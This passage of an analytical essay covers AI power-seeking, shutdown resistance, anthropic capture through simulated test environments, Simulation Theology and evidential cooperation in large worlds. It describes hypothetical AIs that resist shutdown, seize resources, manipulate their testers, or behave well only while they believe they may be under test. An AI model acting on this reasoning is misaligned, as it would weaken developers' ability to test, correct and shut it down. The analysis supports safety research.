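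But a goal close to the intended one can still lead an agent to seek power. The key collector would get more keys if it stayed on, just as the chest opener it was supposed to be would open more chests. The best version of the defence therefore doesn't rely on randomness. It holds that most goals people train into useful agents are easier to achieve with more time and resources, whether or not training gets the details right. This is a claim about what companies want from their agents, so theorems about permutations neither support nor undermine it.

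In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar took a middle position by assuming that training leaves an agent with a goal drawn at random from the many that fit all the rewards it received. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that such an agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Drawing only from these goals is a considerable improvement on drawing from all possible goals. It also suggests that including enough varied shutdowns in training would help, because fewer of the remaining goals would then favour avoiding shutdown.

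Thorstad doubts that the remaining errors would be large enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but harmless. A dangerous agent would have to care far too little about the disempowerment of humanity, or care so much about something else that it outweighed everything. Hand-coded goals can easily go wrong in this way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system, told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, that gives every living person tumours in order to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that language models, unlike Russell's imaginary system, understand what people mean by such an instruction. It is weak evidence of how they would act, because the model was only describing what it would do, with no means of running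 trials and no pressure to finish them quickly.

In a simple calculation, the chance that an agent resists shutdown depends more on how often training fails than on how many outcomes are open to an agent that stays on. Suppose that 90% of the time training produces an agent that accepts shutdown, and the other 10% of the time it produces an agent with a random goal. With three outcomes for staying on, the chance of resistance is 10% of 3/4, or 7.5%. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and 7.5% would hardly be reassuring. Raising the number of outcomes from three to 99 increases the chance of resistance only to 9.9%, while halving the failure rate of training halves it.

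## What an agent should do if it may be inside a simulation

The case for power-seeking depends on the power being real. If the factory agent's bank accounts exist only inside a simulation, emptying them gains the agent nothing outside it, and whoever runs the simulation can switch the agent off. An agent that takes this possibility seriously may have a selfish reason to behave well, even if training gave it a goal that nobody intended.

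### From Bostrom's argument to test environments

In 2003 Bostrom argued that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Almost all civilisations at humanity's present stage die out before they can simulate whole populations of conscious people.
2. Almost none of the civilisations that gain this ability run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
3. Almost all people with experiences like those of humans today live in simulations.

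The argument works by counting. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations that gain the ability, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that each of them runs. If a simulated history contains about as many people as a real one, the fraction of people who live in simulations is

*fN* / (*fN* + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred reaches that stage and runs 1,000 simulations, *fN* is 10 and the fraction is 10/11, or about 91%. The fraction is small only if *fN* is small, which requires the first or second claim to be at least nearly true. Bostrom concluded that nobody can consistently reject all three claims, not that humans live in a simulation. He assumed that computers can produce conscious experience. To get from the third claim to a belief about oneself, he also assumed that people who cannot tell whether they are simulated should treat the fraction as the probability that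 they are.

Humans can only guess *N*, but developers can record it for an AI system because they run the system in artificial environments before release. Suppose the factory agent's developers put it through 1,000 rehearsals with a fake ledger and then install it once. If it can't tell the rehearsals from the real job, it should be about 99.9% confident that it is in a rehearsal.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer argue in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) that a common reason for dismissing the possibility of being in a simulation does not carry over to AI. The reason, which a person might give, is that simulated consciousness is not real consciousness and their own is plainly real. An AI agent, however, perceives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and a simulation can in principle supply exactly the same bits as the world. Developers already test many simple decision-making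 programs that cannot distinguish a test from actual use.

The factory agent also faces a different kind of uncertainty, called self-locating uncertainty, about which of several subjectively identical situations it is in. It could have a correct picture of the world, including the rehearsals, and still not know which run it is in, whereas people who learned that they were in a simulation would have to revise their whole picture of the world.

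### How confident the agent should be

The calculation is harder when the agent doesn't know how many copies of it exist. Philosophers have proposed two main rules, which Bostrom discussed at length. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) defines them in terms of observer-moments, which are brief stretches of an observer's experience, and a reference class, which is the group an agent counts itself among. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an agent treats its present observer-moment as a random draw from those in its reference class that actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), it treats that moment as a random draw from all those that could have existed.

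Suppose the factory agent knows that one real copy of it exists, and thinks there is a 1/1,000 chance that someone is also running a million simulated copies that it could not distinguish from itself.

- With SSA, the agent notes that it would have found itself existing whether or not anyone ran the copies, so its own existence is no evidence that they did. The chance of a million copies stays at 1/1,000. If they exist, the agent is almost certainly one of them, so its credence in being in a simulation is about 0.1%.
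- With SIA, the agent multiplies the probability of each possibility by the number of copies in it. The world with no simulations gets 0.999 × 1, or about 1. The world with simulations gets 0.001 × 1,000,001, or about 1,000. Its credence in being in a simulation is therefore about 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%.

Both rules have uncomfortable consequences. Under SIA, a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion copies also produces a credence of 99.9%, so an agent can become almost certain of an outlandish hypothesis just because it involves enough copies. Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. The 0.1% figure assumes that the agent counts only its indistinguishable copies. If it also counts a billion other observers who exist either way, its credence rises to about 99.9%, because an observer picked at random from this larger group is very unlikely to be this agent unless it has many copies.

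Training might determine whether an agent uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or the self-indication assumption (SIA). In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember any earlier waking. When she wakes, SSA puts the probability of heads at 1/2 and SIA puts it at 1/3. Casper suggests that developers could promote SSA by rewarding correct guesses once per experiment, or SIA by rewarding them at every waking. An agent's confidence that it is in a simulation might then depend on how its guesses were rewarded in training.

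### When good behaviour pays

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described a possible way to control an AI, which he called "anthropic capture". The AI thinks it might be in a simulation, so it tries to behave in ways its simulators will reward. Casper compares this to making the AI believe in an off switch that it cannot stop anyone from pressing. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists anthropic capture alongside methods such as confining an AI or limiting its abilities.

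Let *p* be the agent's credence that it is in a simulation. Suppose that taking over is worth 1 in reality and 0 in a simulation, because the simulators would end the run. Cooperating is worth *c* in reality and *r* in a simulation. Then

EU(cooperate) = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*c*

EU(take over) = (1 − *p*) × 1

and cooperation wins if

*pr* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

The left side is what the agent stands to gain from cooperating if it is in a simulation, and the right side is what it gives up if it is not. Rearranged, the condition is *p* > (1 − *c*)/(*r* + 1 − *c*).

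People might offer an agent 1% of the resources it could seize. If its utility is proportional to its resources, the offer gives it 1% of the utility it would get from seizing them all. An agent that is easily satisfied might get 95% of what it wants from the same offer.

| Agent | *r* | *c* | Credence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wants more, and gets 1% either way | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% |
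| Always wants more, but simulators would give it everything | 1 | 0.01 | About 50% |
| Easily satisfied | 1 | 0.95 | About 5% |
| Almost completely satisfied by 1% | 1 | 0.9995 | About 0.05% |

All four agents cooperate at the 99.9% credence that SIA produced, but only the last one does at the 0.1% that SSA produced. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026) summarises Bostrom's own version of anthropic capture as concerning an AI with easily satisfied goals. Casper explains why it concerns such goals. If an agent's utility rises in proportion to the number of paperclips it makes, the enormous number it could make in a real universe can make up for a low probability that its universe is real.

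But easily satisfied agents also have the least reason to take over. Suppose a takeover in reality succeeds with probability *s*, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. The right side of the condition then becomes (1 − *p*)(*s* − *c*). If *s* is 0.9, the agent with *c* = 0.95 cooperates even when it is certain that its surroundings are real. Anthropic capture therefore affects only agents that expect to gain from attempting a takeover, but not so much that they would ignore the risk of being in a simulation.

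An agent's belief that it has simulators might also fade. Casper expects the agent to become less confident if it sees no sign of intervention. For example, if it starts at 50% and expects any simulators to interfere visibly in 10% of months, its credence falls to about 22% after a year without visible interference. However, simulators who step in only to punish bad behaviour would leave a well-behaved agent alone, so that agent would learn nothing from such a year.

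### What the simulators might want

So far the simulators have rewarded cooperation. They might instead be studying how takeovers happen, or want to watch an exciting one, or be hostile to the agent. If they reward cooperation with probability *a* and takeover with probability *b*, paying *r* in each case, the condition for cooperating becomes

*p*(*a* − *b*)*r* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*).

An agent that has no idea what its simulators want should set *a* equal to *b*. The left side is then zero, so the simulators give the agent no reason to cooperate, however sure it is that they exist. If *a* is even modestly higher than *b*, the agent has some reason to cooperate. With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.4, the easily satisfied agent cooperates if its credence is above 20%.

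This objection is much stronger against cosmic simulations than against ordinary test environments. The factory agent has no evidence about what a civilisation outside the universe wants, but it can be fairly sure that its developers want it to keep honest accounts. But developers usually reward an agent for passing their tests by releasing it, and an agent that behaves well only because it might be in a test loses that reason once it is convinced that the tests are over.

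According to Habdank's summary, the economist Robin Hanson advises anyone who might be simulated to give more weight to the present, give less weight to other people and be more entertaining, other things being equal. One reason to favor the present is that a simulation may stop at any time. This could weaken an AI agent's motives for both seeking power and cooperating. The factory agent with a ten-year goal paid $50,000 for a report with a 20% chance of saving its job. If it expected its world to end within a year, keeping the job would be worth only about $100,000 and the report about $20,000, so it would not buy the report. But it would also care less about any reward the simulators might give it later.

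### Promising to simulate a hostile AI

Humans could respond to the uncertainty about simulators by announcing what they will reward, in the hope of running the simulations later. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) traces the idea to a message Rolf Nelson posted on the SL4 discussion board in 2007, seven years before Bostrom's book. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) describes Nelson's proposal as having a future friendly AI test simulated versions of young rogue AIs, so that a real rogue AI would be unsure whether it was one of them. Turchin's text is itself addressed to future AIs and offers them selfish reasons not to exterminate humanity.

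The promise in Matolcsi's post is roughly that, if humanity survives, its descendants will simulate AIs that are about to take over a planet and reward those that leave a little for the inhabitants. Matolcsi argues that a real AI that has defeated humanity would spare it, because the AI cannot tell whether it is in one of these simulations and would give up very little by doing so. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had argued that decision theory would not rescue humanity in this way. Matolcsi wrote the post partly in reply to him, and a long dispute followed on the forum LessWrong.

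One example from the dispute involves an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants corkscrews. One is real and the other is simulated, but neither knows which it is. If the real AI gives up a planet, it loses that planet, but if the simulated one does, the simulators give it ten real ones. Each AI therefore sees giving up a planet as an even chance of losing one planet or gaining ten, for an average gain of 4.5 planets. The example only requires that the simulated AI can't tell it is in a simulation, so it doesn't have to be a copy of the real one.

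Critics replied that a capable AI probably could tell whether it was in a simulation. The descendants running the simulations don't know which rogue AIs arise in reality, so they have to guess. Suppose about a trillion designs look equally plausible to them, and they can run a million simulations. Any given design then has only a one-in-a-million chance of being simulated. An AI that could work out that its own design really does arise would therefore be almost certain that it was real. Supporters answered that a young AI is unlikely to know more than an advanced civilisation does about which AIs arise. That seems right about a young AI, but an AI that had already taken control could spare humanity while it studied the question, and change its mind later.

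Another objection is that an AI that cares about how resources are used in the real world may not care how many of its copies are in simulations. Such an AI can instead compare what it would gain and lose from a policy of sparing humanity, across all the ways history might go. Suppose humanity survives in one history out of ten and gives the AI ten planets there, while the AI wins in the other nine and leaves humanity one planet in each. The policy gains the AI ten planets and loses it nine. If humanity survives in only one history out of twenty, the AI gains ten and loses nineteen. The number of simulations does not affect this calculation. The offer fails if humanity never had a chance of surviving, since there would be no history in which humans could reward the AI. Even if humanity had a chance, the AI might prefer another use for the planet.

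Some critics also described the offer as a kind of threat, which a sensible AI would ignore as a matter of policy. Supporters answered that it is not a threat, since the simulators would reward the AI for mercy and would not destroy anything the AI values.

Even if the offer is sound, the AI may have to weigh it against other unlikely possibilities. A contributor to the forum discussion *Alignment by default* points out that surviving humans might build a rival AI. Sparing them might also delay the AI's plan to collect the Sun's energy, leaving it exposed for longer to aliens or a nearby supernova. The contributor adds that these risks matter less to an AI that can quickly take complete control of the solar system, so a more powerful AI might be more likely to spare humans. This is plausible if the AI already takes the offer seriously, but its power would not give it a reason to believe the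 offer.

### Agents that care only about reality

Designers will often want an AI to care only about the real world. Even when such an agent is in a simulation, it gives no weight to rewards or punishments there. The philosopher Adam Elga imagined making a villain cooperate by creating simulated duplicates of him and threatening them with torture. Kovarik and colleagues note that this would not work on an agent that cared only about the real world. But they show that such an agent can still have a reason to cooperate if its actions in a simulation affect what others do outside it.

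Their example is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies' agents can each cooperate or defect. With one common set of payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both defect and get 1.

Suppose that, before choosing, the agents watch a single simulation of themselves playing. They then know that they are in reality and that nobody will see what they do next, so they defect. The simulated agents can work this out too, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating.

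Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the agents at every level of simulation run a simulation of their own before they choose. To stop the chain from going on forever, the device rejects each request with a small probability, say 1%. When it does, the agents at that level must choose without running a simulation. The agents one level up see the result and then choose, and this repeats at each level until the real agents act. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

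Whatever an agent sees, it now has a 99% chance of being in a simulation. Suppose both agents follow a "grim trigger" strategy: cooperate unless the record shows a defection, and defect if it does. An agent that considers defecting can reason as follows:

- If it is in reality (1%), it gets 5 instead of 3 and gains 2.
- If it is in a simulation (99%), the agents above it see the defection and defect in turn. The real outcome is then 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2.

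On average, defecting costs it 1.96. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable as long as the chance of running another simulation is above 1/2.

The general theorem is that this game is strategically equivalent to playing the original game repeatedly, where the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. If *p* is the chance that the device runs another simulation, the *k*th round, counting from zero, has weight *p*^*k*(1 − *p*). SSA with the narrowest reference class gives the same result as SIA, because each agent knows before choosing how many simulations lie below it, and only one pair of agents in the chain sees that number.

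Because of the equivalence, the weaknesses of repeated games also apply here. Mutual defection is still stable, and so are unfair arrangements, such as one agent forcing the other to accept exploitation whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect people to agree to use the device only if they all expect to gain from it. A known limit on the number of simulations is a more serious problem in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents who have watched the maximum number know that they are real and defect. The agents one level down then have no reason to cooperate, and the same reasoning leads to defection at every lower level.

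The agents must also be unable to tell simulation from reality. This is easy to arrange in some cases. Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity only if the other does. They could each send a program to a trusted third party, who would run the nested simulations and donate up to $100,000 for each of them. The programs receive only a list of numbers, so they can't tell whether they are being simulated. If the programs had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts to make the donations, the simulations would need a convincing copy of the banks' systems. The factory agent would be even harder to fool, because it deals with suppliers, machines and accounts.

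### Testing an agent that knows it is in a test

Anthropic capture controls an agent through its uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation, but the same uncertainty makes it harder to test what the agent would do if nothing held it back. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a testing system that learns a model of the world, runs a proposed AI inside that model, and shows people the future the AI steers towards. If the model is accurate, it may include the fact that humans have built such a system, and the AI may discover that it is running inside one.

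Hibbard proposes defining the tested agent's goals in terms of the simulated world. An agent with goals about the real world might use its actions in the simulation to manipulate the people watching. If its goals concern only the simulation, it has no reason to put on a good performance to win its release. It might still offer to work for its testers in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favour. Hibbard therefore requires each run to finish before anyone looks at it. The agent can learn this rule too, and will then know that the testers can't see its offer in time to help it.

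In terms of the earlier condition, taking over the simulated world is now worth as much to the agent as taking over the real world would be to an agent with real-world goals. Nobody will reward or punish it during the run, so its credence in being in a simulation no longer affects its choice. This should give a more reliable test than one in which the agent behaves well because it fears its simulators. A designer can rewrite the goals of Hibbard's agents to refer to a different world because those goals are explicit. But nobody knows how to do this for language-model agents, which get their goals from training.

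### Simulation Theology

Habdank proposes the opposite, making the belief in simulators stronger and more specific. Simulation Theology, as Habdank calls it, is a worldview constructed for AI systems in which the universe is a training run. In this worldview, a "Higher-Level Optimizer" outside the universe uses human lives to train a network that it will later put to work, much as engineers train a robot's control program by pooling the experience of thousands of simulated robots.

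This story is meant to settle what the simulators want. They need varied data from people who choose freely, so an AI that killed, coerced or manipulated people, or made their lives uniform, would spoil the run. The AI can't replace humans, because only human lives update the network. It therefore has three reasons to protect people: they are the purpose of the world, its own existence ends if the run ends, and the Optimizer sees everything it does. Habdank chose these tenets because they would make an AI behave well, and does not present them as established facts about the universe.

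Habdank also gives a condition for deterrence. Let *p* be the AI's credence in the worldview, *q* the probability that a harmful plan would trigger an intervention or end the run, *L* the value the AI places on the run continuing, and *G* its expected gain from the plan. The plan is irrational if

*pqL* > *G*.

With a credence of 5% and a 10% chance of triggering a response, *L* must be more than 200 times *G* for the condition to hold. *L* is the value of the whole run, and shutting down one AI does not end the run, so the condition gives the AI no reason to resist being shut down.

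Habdank argues that the AI should do no harm at all because it can't see how much harm the Optimizer will tolerate, and so cannot estimate *q*. This is the weakest step in the argument, because an expected-utility maximiser acts on its best estimate even when the estimate is poor, and the AI has some evidence. If the worldview is true, the run has continued through every war and famine in history, which suggests that *q* is low for harms on that scale. The argument for caution works better for the disempowerment of all humanity, which has no precedent.

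Habdank has not trained the worldview into a model and reports no experimental results. The paper proposes an experiment comparing nine versions of the same model. One would receive no further training and another would learn the full worldview. Three would each learn only one part of it: an all-seeing observer, a dependence on human welfare, or a plain statement that human flourishing matters. The other four would receive ordinary safety training, a threat of shutdown, an equally elaborate cosmology with no bearing on good behaviour, or the worldview's rules without the story behind them. Researchers would measure how often each version acts covertly, whether it accepts shutdown, and how much its behaviour changes when it seems to be unobserved.

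The comparison with the plain rules is the most useful part of the design. If a model trained only on the rules behaves just as well, the simulation story adds nothing and developers can drop it. Researchers could run a first version of the experiment without training, by putting each set of ideas into the instructions a model receives before a conversation. Habdank warns that this would be weaker evidence, because a model can ignore such instructions or treat them as a role to play.

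Habdank also insists that developers tell the model that the worldview is a construction and that its central premise is unproven. This is more honest than tricking an AI into believing in simulators, and probably safer, since Casper warns that an AI reasoning from a falsehood may reach unpredictable conclusions. But telling the model this may also lower *p*, which would weaken the deterrent in proportion. Habdank would therefore rely mainly on the AI coming to share the worldview's purpose, keep deterrence as a backstop, and measure how the model's behaviour changes with its credence.

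## Cooperation with distant agents that reason alike

Some theorists argue that an agent has a reason to promote, here on Earth, the things valued by civilisations so far away that no signal will ever cross the gap. Unlike simulators, these civilisations cannot reward the agent or switch it off. But by promoting their values, the agent gains evidence that agents who reason as it does are promoting its own values where they live. Whether that gives it a reason to act depends on the dispute over how to read P(*o* | *a*) in the formula for expected utility.

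### Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take both.

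Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action only by what it causes. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the agent's credence that the box is full is *p*, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × *p* and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so CDT recommends taking both.

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by how things are likely to be, given that it takes that action. It can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if it takes one box, and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 if it takes both. It therefore takes one box, and would do the same if the predictor were right only 51% of the time.

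EDT has so far seemed to earn agents more than CDT, but the smoking lesion problem counts against it. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer. Among people without the lesion, 1% get the cancer. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) value smoking at $1,000 to the agent and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, because refraining would not remove a lesion. An EDT agent seems to refrain, because if 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion, the expected payoff is $207,000 given smoking and $794,000 given refraining. Most people find refraining absurd, since the agent gives up a pleasure only to avoid bad news about itself.

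*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a guide to objections in this field, summarises the "tickle defence" that defenders of EDT offer in reply. The lesion presumably works by producing a desire to smoke, and the agent can notice that desire before it chooses. Once it has noticed, smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion, so EDT allows the agent to smoke.

Yudkowsky and Soares instead propose functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet if one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly does too. Similarly, a predictor with an accurate model of the agent in effect runs the same calculation as the agent. When an FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, it therefore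 also imagines that the predictor has left one empty, so it takes only one box. The lesion doesn't run the agent's calculation, so the agent imagines the same risk of cancer whether or not it smokes, and it chooses to smoke.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option certain to be worse than another, and that it fails to take one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor might not run anything like the agent's procedure. It might, for example, base its prediction on which company built the agent. FDT also lacks a clear formal statement, so it is hard to say how similar two procedures must be to count as the same one.

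### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

That question matters when two agents are alike but not identical. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two companies' agents, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose both companies now run the same model with slightly different instructions, and the agents play once without being able to communicate.

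If each agent expects the other to choose as it does with probability *q*, EDT compares

EU(cooperate) = 3*q*

EU(defect) = *q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

and cooperates if *q* is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. CDT treats the other agent's choice as settled. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, defecting beats cooperating by 1 + *p*, so CDT defects even against an exact copy. FDT cooperates with an exact copy, because their shared procedure can only produce 3 for both or 1 for both.

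| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box, if the predictor models the agent |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain, unless the tickle defence works | Smoke |
| Dilemma with an exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Dilemma with a near-copy | Defect | Cooperate if *q* > 5/7 | Probably cooperate, but the theory is unclear |

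The philosopher David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma between copies is a Newcomb problem for each player, where the other player's choice takes the place of the box's contents.

### From one copy to a large universe

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) extends this reasoning to the rest of the universe. It starts with a game adapted from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter, saying that the organiser chose them because they think alike. Each can give every other player $2 or keep $5. Each player gets $5 if all keep and $38 if all give. If the others' choices are fixed, keeping always earns a player $5 more than giving, so a player who keeps while the rest give gets $43. But a player who thinks like the others should expect them to make the same choice, whichever it is.

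Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the proposal that agents across the universe are playing a game of this kind. It has four premises:

1. The world is large enough to contain a vast number of agents.
2. Some of these agents' decisions correlate with this agent's.
3. Some of the correlated agents have different values, and this agent can promote those values where it is, at little cost to its own.
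4. Such correlations should guide an agent's choice.

The agents must also care about what happens outside their own regions, which rules out a factory agent that cares only about its own pumps.

Oesterheld describes an agent that wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little of it remains. The agent can reduce suffering a bit further, which is worth 1 to agents with its values, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to agents elsewhere who value such things. An art lover lives somewhere else, in a world that is already full of art but also has much misery that would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, the suffering reducer's choice to build the happy society is evidence that the art lover will relieve the misery.

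Distant agents can cooperate even if they can't help each other directly. Agent A can help B, B can help C, and C can help A. If all three reason alike, A's help to B is evidence that C will help A. Agents who never cooperate will also receive some benefits, but this doesn't remove the reason to cooperate, because the return an agent can expect depends on how many others make decisions that correlate with its own, not on how many free-ride.

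The expected return from helping depends on how strongly an agent's choice to help indicates that distant agents will help it too. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit of value by helping, and its choice is evidence that each of a million distant agents is slightly more likely to give it 1 unit. Helping breaks even if this evidence raises the probability for each distant agent by 1 in a million. An increase of 1 in 100,000 makes the expected benefit 10 units, while an increase of 1 in 10 million makes it only 0.1. Nobody knows how to measure the increase to within a factor of a hundred, which is the difference between these two cases.

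A larger universe makes up for a weaker correlation between agents. Oesterheld also argues that relying on weak correlations is not a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous prize dominates every decision. Suppose an agent's decision to cooperate raises the probability that each of a million others will help by 1 in 100,000. If these small shifts are mostly independent, the agent can be confident of getting roughly ten extra helpers. If the million agents all respond together or not at all, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million extra helpers and will almost certainly get none. The expected benefit is ten helpers in both cases, but the second is much closer to Pascal's mugging.

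### Trades, threats and races to commit

ECL works by a different mechanism from acausal trade, though people often confuse the two. In ECL, an agent reasons, "if I help, agents like me are probably helping too". In acausal trade, an agent reasons, "I will do this for you if you do that for me". Because neither party can send a message, each must model the other well enough to predict whether it would keep the bargain.

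Suppose an AI on Earth wants forests and an AI in another galaxy wants bells. The Earth AI works out that the other would plant a forest, but only if it predicted that the Earth AI would make bells. The other AI works out that the Earth AI would make bells, but only if it predicted the forest. If both predictions are good, each has a reason to do its part, even if the two minds are nothing alike. So agents can trade even when their decisions aren't already correlated, but each needs a detailed model of a mind it has never observed.

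Detailed models also make threats possible. Suppose the distant AI threatens to create something the Earth AI hates unless the Earth AI makes bells. The Earth AI loses 10 if it makes the bells. If the threat is carried out, the Earth AI loses 50 and the distant AI loses 1. An agent that takes the threat as given would make the bells, since it would rather lose 10 than 50. But if the distant AI predicts a refusal, it has no reason to threaten, because it would gain nothing and would lose 1 by following through. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT agents resist extortion for this reason, as the blackmailer is modelling the same procedure that produces the refusal. An agent that has never modelled the blackmailer is also safe, because nothing the blackmailer decides can influence it.

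The defence fails against a blackmailer that has bound itself to carry out its threats whatever it predicts, because a victim that refuses to give in then loses 50. Each side therefore gains by binding itself before it thinks about what the other has done, and the result is a commitment race. Suppose two AIs are dividing 10 units. If one has irrevocably committed to take 8, the other does best to accept 2. If both commit to take 8 before looking, the deal collapses and both get nothing. When the agents can't communicate, the winner is the one that commits at an earlier stage of its own reasoning, and clock time matters little. Committing that early means committing while it still knows very little about the world or about what it is giving up.

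A commenter on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* tentatively suggested that commitment races make little sense in ECL on its own. That seems right for simple cases, because an agent can't gain by demanding a large share if its demand is evidence that every agent like it is demanding the same. For the same reason, Oesterheld argues, a player called Dennis can't profit from the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis", since a player called Dana will have thought of a similar rule that exempts her.

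### Whether correlation is a reason to act

A causal decision theorist accepts that the correlations might exist but denies that they matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts an act's efficacy with its auspiciousness. Helping a distant civilisation is auspicious because it is a sign of good things elsewhere, but it does not cause them. Critics object that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem end up richer. The causalist replies that the problem rewards irrationality, since anyone who left with $1,000,000 could have left with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. The causalist can even agree that it is wise to become the kind of person who takes one box before the prediction is made, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake.

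This reply has respectable support. Oesterheld reports a survey published in 2014 in which about 30% of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and about 20% favoured taking one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour taking both.

Other cases are harder for causalists to explain, though. In one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, you must choose between two bets on whether the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if it was and loses $1 if it wasn't. Bet 2 wins $1 if it was and loses $10 if it wasn't. CDT takes Bet 1, because your choice can't alter the past and Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off in either case. But anyone who takes Bet 1 loses $1, because the past didn't cause them to take Bet 2, while anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Some causalists doubt that this is a genuine decision problem, and others have amended the theory to deal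 with it.

An AI that starts out with CDT might not keep it. If it expects developers to copy it, it can cause all the copies to cooperate by changing its own decision rule beforehand, and CDT recommends doing so. But the change affects only copies of the altered agent and predictions based on it. Distant civilisations did not get their decision procedures from the AI, so a CDT agent has no reason to rewrite itself to cooperate with them.

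An agent that is unsure whether CDT or EDT is right might still cooperate. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, replace the money in Newcomb's problem with doses of a life-saving drug, one in the transparent box and either ten or none in the other. According to CDT, taking one box loses one life. According to EDT, with a 99% reliable predictor, it saves 8.8 more lives than taking both. An agent with 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT should therefore take both boxes if nobody else is involved. But suppose 1,025 other agents face the same choice, and if the agent takes one box, each of them is 1% more likely to do the same. EDT's stakes are then 11.25 times as large, while CDT's are unchanged, and the two theories balance. With more agents than that, the agent should take one box.

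The arithmetic holds if the agent cares about strangers' lives as much as about those nearby, and if it treats uncertainty about decision theory like uncertainty about empirical facts. The second condition is doubtful, because a causalist who thinks EDT is confused may not want to let it control every decision just because more is at stake if it is right. Even *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, which defends ECL, grants that someone who was nearly certain of CDT and cooperated only because of this wager could fairly be accused of giving in to Pascal's mugging.

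### How alike an AI and an alien would be

Many cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite or at least vast, so the existence of other agents is the least contested premise. It is more doubtful that their decisions correlate with those of an Earth-built AI. Oesterheld argues that this correlation can extend to agents with quite different values, because a decision rule such as evidential decision theory (EDT) can serve any goal. The orthogonality thesis supports this, since if intelligence and goals vary independently, some agents should reason much like an Earth-built AI but have different goals.

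The agents must also be cooperating for similar reasons. As Oesterheld points out, acting for a reason gives an agent no evidence about others who don't know or care about that reason. An AI that helps strangers because its trainers rewarded helpfulness learns little about whether an alien that has worked through the argument for ECL will cooperate. The AI gains that evidence only if it cooperates because of the argument.

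DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, raises a more damaging doubt. Agents may correlate much more strongly with others who share their values than with those who don't. Suppose the earlier example included another million distant agents, all with the same values as the agent on Earth. Each of them that helps a stranger sets their shared values back by 1. If the Earth agent's decision to help is evidence that raises the probability of helping by 1 in 100,000 for each stranger and 1 in 50,000 for each like-minded agent, it gains 10 from the strangers, loses 20 through the like-minded agents and loses 1 by helping, so it ends up 11 worse off. A universe ten times larger would only increase the loss. In a large enough world, the result depends on the ratio between the two correlations, and there is almost no evidence about that ratio.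 DiGiovanni thinks the problem applies to humans and early AIs, and probably to advanced superintelligences too.

Negative correlations would also be bad for ECL, since helping would then be evidence that others refuse. This worry is weaker, because learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates should normally raise one's estimate of how many do. A large population also can't be made up mostly of opposites, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree.

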